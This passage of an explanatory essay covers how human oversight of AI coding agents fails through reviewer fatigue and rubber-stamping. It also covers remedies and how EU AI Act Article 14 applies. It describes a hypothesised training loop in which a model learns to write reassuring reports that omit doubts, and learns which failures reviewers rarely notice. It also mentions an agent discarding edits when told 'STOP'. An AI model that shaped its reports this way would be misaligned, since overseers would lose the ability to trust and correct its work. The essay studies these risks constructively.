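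Companies may not have those hours. After an earlier incident in Amazon's cloud business, the proposed remedy was peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems. The commentator behind Last Week in AWS objected that this needs the people Amazon had been laying off. A tired senior engineer may also approve changes without reading them, in which case the rule mostly just makes a more senior person share responsibility for mistakes. And if Amazon's account of its outage is right, the outage might have been prevented by limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread, but not by reviewing AI-written code.

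### The argument that oversight wears people down

Choosing better questions helps only if the person answering them can still judge well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens this ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). A supervisor has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its side effects, while the agent works faster than they can read. People cope by approving quickly, which gives them less practice at looking for evidence and doubting plausible answers, so they get worse at both. When a rare and serious fault appears, they are poorly prepared, much like Bainbridge's plant operators.

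Mitchell and colleagues add that training could turn this decline into a feedback loop. Suppose one agent reports, "I removed a half-second wait and don't know why it was there," and another reports, "The page is now faster and all tests pass." A tired developer will probably approve the second report sooner, because the first one creates work. If the AI company counts approvals as successes when it trains the next model, that model learns to write reports like the second. Its users then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less reliable as a measure of quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company rewards approval and assumes it is rewarding correct work. A model might also learn which kinds of failure people rarely notice.

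The evidence for the first part of this argument is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which fits a short-term decline. Most of the evidence for a lasting decline comes from outside programming. But participants in the planted-fault experiment improved once they saw their results, so people can apparently get better at overseeing by doing it, provided someone tells them what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues may therefore be right about most workplaces because people there don't get this feedback, which a team could change.

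The feedback loop is a hypothesis that an AI company could test by training one model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones. The company could then plant the same faults in both models' work and check whether fresh reviewers miss more of them when they read the second model's reports.

### Remedies for tired or unpractised reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies, some for companies that make agents and some for companies that use them. They took most of these remedies from earlier research on automation and how people work with computers, and have not tested them on coding agents.

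| Remedy | Failure it addresses | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Accepting the agent's answer before thinking | The reviewer records a view first, or answers a question about the decision | Time and annoyance at each decision |
| Interfaces that restore awareness | Losing track of the agent's work | The agent presents related changes together, and the screen points out what needs judgement | Design work by the agent's maker |
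| Rotation, shifts and breaks | Fatigue | People switch tasks or share long supervision between them | Time to hand over, and more staff |
| Training | Mistaking fluent answers for correct ones | People study typical errors and learn to notice their own flagging attention | Working time |
| Practice without AI | Loss of skill | Developers regularly do the work themselves | Slower work at those times |
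| Changed roles and targets | Pressure to approve | Reviewers don't profit from approving, and managers drop targets for volume | Lower measured output |

Friction could help developers think of what might be wrong, the step that participants in the planted-fault experiment found hardest. Before showing a developer the agent's plan for a faster password-reset page, the tool could prompt the developer to write down what the page must never do. Someone who has just written "reveal who is a customer" is more likely to wonder why the agent removed a delay. This takes perhaps a minute, which is reasonable for log-in code but too long for a change to a button's colour.

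Some of these practices conflict. Rotation keeps reviewers fresh but moves them away from the code they know best. A reviewer with no stake in a change has less reason to approve it without careful review, but probably knows less about it than the developer who requested it. A team with high cognitive debt might do better with breaks than with rotation.

Practicing without AI may reduce output only slightly. If agents double a developer's output, working one day a month without them loses half of that day's usual output, or about 2.4% of the total for a month of 21 working days. Nobody knows whether one day a month is enough to preserve a skill. A team could find out by timing how long its developers take to repair a fault unaided, and could use a comprehension audit to check whether they still understand the system.

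A company has to measure its reviewers to find out whether these practices work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the changes get more complicated. Both patterns can also mean that reviewers have become more skilled, so testing whether they catch deliberately planted faults gives more direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurement is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against staff, and that people who know the measure will start to work towards it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the review window open for longer without reading more carefully.

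### Will people adapt, or will better AI make this unnecessary?

One objection is that the effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt while agents keep changing. The comparison is imperfect, but people may still adapt, probably depending on whether they find out about their mistakes. They notice a useless search result at once, but may never learn about a software defect that causes no visible error.

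Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, and some of the remedies they propose are tools. But explanations can be wrong, people seldom read them closely, and a convincing one can increase misplaced trust. Better logs also don't help someone who is tired from approving changes for six hours.

The most far-reaching objection is that alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that alignment often relies on people's ratings, which suffer from the same inattention. They add that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, so human ratings correct the models less than they used to. But this also weakens their argument that tired approvals feed back into training, since those approvals matter less if companies hardly use them. Their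 case is stronger where it doesn't depend on training, because even a well-aligned agent can't take into account that a half-second wait protects customers if nobody wrote that down.

A practical objection is that friction drives people to switch safeguards off. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance, and Claude Code's users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks off. A stricter safeguard can therefore provide less protection. For example, if a safeguard stops 60% of dangerous actions when enabled but a third of users disable it, it stops 40% overall. A milder version that stops 50%, and that only 5% of users disable, stops 47.5%.

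Companies could reduce this problem by requiring extra steps only for actions that are hard to undo, and by letting an administrator decide who may turn those steps off. Administrators can misjudge too, and developers may move to tools that nobody manages. The makers of agents could settle much of the argument by publishing how many dangerous actions each safeguard stops and how many users disable it.

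### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
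- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The maker either builds them in or specifies them for the organisation that uses the system.

These duties aim to give people effective control, so a formal right to refuse wouldn't satisfy them. Some, such as halting in a safe state, would be hard to meet with current coding agents. Gemini CLI's agent responded to "STOP" by discarding recent edits. A safe halt would probably need something like Yan's proposed display of completed and cancelled actions. Awareness of the risks may achieve little by itself, since developers who knew about them were no more careful in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

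Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its maker intends it for a use on a fixed list, which covers eight areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Writing software isn't on the list. *AI Agents Under EU Law* accordingly classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but for coding agents it names only transparency duties and, where their code goes into digital products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The reset page contains no AI, so the AI Act doesn't apply to the page itself, regardless of how many agents worked on it.

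The duties haven't started yet, even for high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them that July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations among the reasons. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that its maker intends only for automation, convenience or helping users.

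Most coding agents therefore probably fall outside Article 14, but some could come under it. According to the draft guidelines, if a maker presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. A general agent that can sort job applications as well as edit code might then count as high-risk. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough to prevent this if the advertising suggested the agent was suitable for them. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

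The European Commission explains elsewhere in the draft that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act was not written with agents in mind and leaves critical gaps, including in oversight.

Some remedies could themselves count as high-risk uses. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If an employer used AI to track how carefully its developers review code, that tracking system could fall under Article 14 even though the coding agent did not.
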